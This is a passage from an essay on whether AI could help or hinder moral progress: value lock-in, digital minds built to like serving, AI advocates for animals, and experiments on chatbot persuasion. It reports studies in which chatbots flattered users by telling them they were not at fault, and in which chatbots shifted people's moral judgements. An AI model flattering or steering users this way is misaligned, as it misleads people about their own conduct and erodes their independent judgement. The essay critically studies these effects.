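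Past rulers' failures to make their rule permanent are weak evidence against lock-in by AGI. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, but foreign armies ended it, and a state with no foreign rivals would not face that danger. A better objection is that the people attempting lock-in would have to solve alignment, gain overwhelming power, and agree on what to preserve. There is less doubt that some people would try, since politicians have already used constitutions and treaties to protect decisions from later voters.

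### Beings who cannot speak for themselves

Many victims of past wrongs argued, protested and went on strike. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* that animals and people who have not been born can't do this. Neither could digital minds that designers might build to serve willingly and enjoy it, even though the arrangement might still be wrong.

It is hard to say whether designing digital minds to like their work would be wrong. If such a mind wants to continue, it is difficult to say who has been harmed. But its makers would have chosen its preferences for their own benefit, so its contentment would not mean what a free worker's contentment means. Slaves who ran away during the Civil War showed that they rejected defences of slavery like Fitzhugh's. Digital minds designed to stay would never provide such evidence, even if something was wrong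 with their lives. Asking them would not settle the matter either, because their makers would also have shaped their answers.

MacAskill extends the worry to human children. If parents or governments could choose the next generation's values, they might produce citizens who sincerely approve of whatever regime they are born into, and that regime would hardly need surveillance. These citizens would also be unlikely to question old beliefs. Such questioning may depend on new generations, though older people do sometimes change their minds, as many West Germans did about the death penalty.

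Outsiders have ended practices on behalf of powerless people, including suspects under torture and condemned prisoners. Those victims could at least describe what was happening to them, and most voters gave up little by sparing them. If an economy came to depend on digital workers, their owners would have as much to lose as the planters of the American South did, and the workers would never run away as some enslaved people did.

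### Cheaper substitutes and greater wealth

AI could also make some reversals easier. If machines could do farm and factory work for less than it costs to feed and guard a prisoner, few people would gain from forced labour. AI-assisted research might also make animal-free meat cheap and good enough to replace conventional meat. But technology can also make the old practice cheaper, as it did with whaling, and most Americans in the burger survey preferred beef even at equal prices. Machines that replaced forced workers would also remove whatever leverage those workers had, and if the machines had minds, they might be exploited in turn.

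Great wealth might also help because once people have most of what they want, an extra dollar does them little good, so even a weak wish to help others could lead them to spend much of their money that way. Forethought describes "moral trade", in which people who care strongly about a wrong pay others to stop it, for example by paying a shop to discount alternatives to animal products. Britain did something similar when it compensated its slaveowners. In a much richer world, reformers could afford many more such payments.

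MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that wealth alone would make people generous. They estimate that the world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion in total. A 5% return on that would be $800 billion a year. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Some desires also have no natural limit, such as the wish to own more than a rival.

### Moral advice and advocates

An AI system that reasoned better than any philosopher might notice wrongs that people miss. MacAskill and Moorhouse see this as a reason for hope, because many moral disputes come from false beliefs about facts or from errors that people would admit once someone pointed them out. Condorcet, for example, feared that freed slaves would take revenge, a factual belief that good advice might have corrected.

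But people may not ask for such advice, or may ignore it. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve their aims, but rarely whether those aims are wrong. People could use AI in the same way. Even those who sincerely wanted moral guidance might start from different values and reach different conclusions without making any mistake. The histories of torture and slavery also suggest that recognising the wrong was often not the main obstacle.

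AI could perhaps speak for those who cannot speak for themselves. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes that AI systems could represent people in lawmaking that affects them but that they cannot handle themselves. These people could correct a representative that misunderstood them. Hens could not, so the designers of an AI advocate for hens would have to decide what hens want. The designers might also be the only people to check that decision, just as the experts who ran the sterilisation programmes were the only people to check theirs. The advocate would still represent hens more constantly than anyone does now, but a legislature could ignore it.

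Another idea is to build AI that refuses to behave badly on its user's behalf. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how this could backfire. In the model, people meet in pairs and choose whether to cooperate. Some are selfish, while others will cooperate if they expect the same in return. Each person acts through an AI system, either a "moral" one that always cooperates or an unrestricted one.

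Suppose, with invented payoffs, that two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. A person who visibly chooses the moral AI system can persuade a wary partner to cooperate, so both get 3 instead of 1. But a selfish partner who sees that choice can defect and get 5. Ao and Wu assume that types with higher payoffs become more common over time, so selfish people multiply until nobody wants the moral system. If users can refuse to deal with anyone whose AI is unrestricted, cooperation can last, though the model also has outcomes in which it doesn't. Ao and Wu offer no data, and people's values don't spread only according to what they earn. Still, the model shows how a technology could improve behaviour for a while and leave fewer people who care about behaving well.

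### What experiments have measured

Experiments with existing chatbots give some evidence about moral advice from AI. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. One test used 2,000 posts for which members of an online forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer that they were not at fault in 51% of these cases.

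Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Some talked to a flattering chatbot and the others to one that disagreed more readily. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the flattering one rated themselves about one point more in the right, and they were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also thought its answers were better and were more willing to use it again, which gives developers a commercial reason to build advisers that rarely tell people they are wrong. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may flatter less. The experiment also compared only the two chatbots, so it cannot show whether either is better or worse than no advice.

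Chatbots can also change moral judgements directly. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. Each person then discussed four cases with a chatbot that tried to change their rating and four with one that kept to neutral topics. The first argued for leniency if the initial rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, ratings of the cases where it had urged leniency fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation and to 6.8 at the follow-up. Among the 26 people it had urged to be stricter, ratings of those cases rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of the neutral cases barely moved.

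People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give one closer to the middle next time, even without persuasion. Because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle, this tendency would look like persuasion. The neutral cases are a weak check on this, because their ratings averaged about 5.5, where upward and downward drift would largely cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analysis ruled this explanation out, but a larger study that chose the direction of persuasion at random would be more convincing. Even if the effect is real, it is not evidence of moral improvement, since the same chatbot made people both stricter and more lenient.

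Evidence about whole populations is more limited. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) examines whether people and chatbots reinforce each other's beliefs until a society settles on false ones. In records of real conversations, the variety of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly after new versions of GPT came out, and stayed lower. This fits the hypothesis, but people may have found new uses for a better tool, and a narrower range of topics doesn't show that their values have become fixed.

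The largest experiments concern persuasion, which public campaigns depend on. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and had time to research them. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a later study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

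The advantage seems to come from speed and volume. AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to roughly human speed and length, debaters who had trained against it did just as well. The topics were current policies, and the ratings came straight after the conversation, so the results don't show that AI could undo a long-held belief like those that supported foot-binding. They suggest that a small campaign could reach many people without a leader like Clarkson. But the industry it opposes could use the same systems, and would usually have more money to spend on them.
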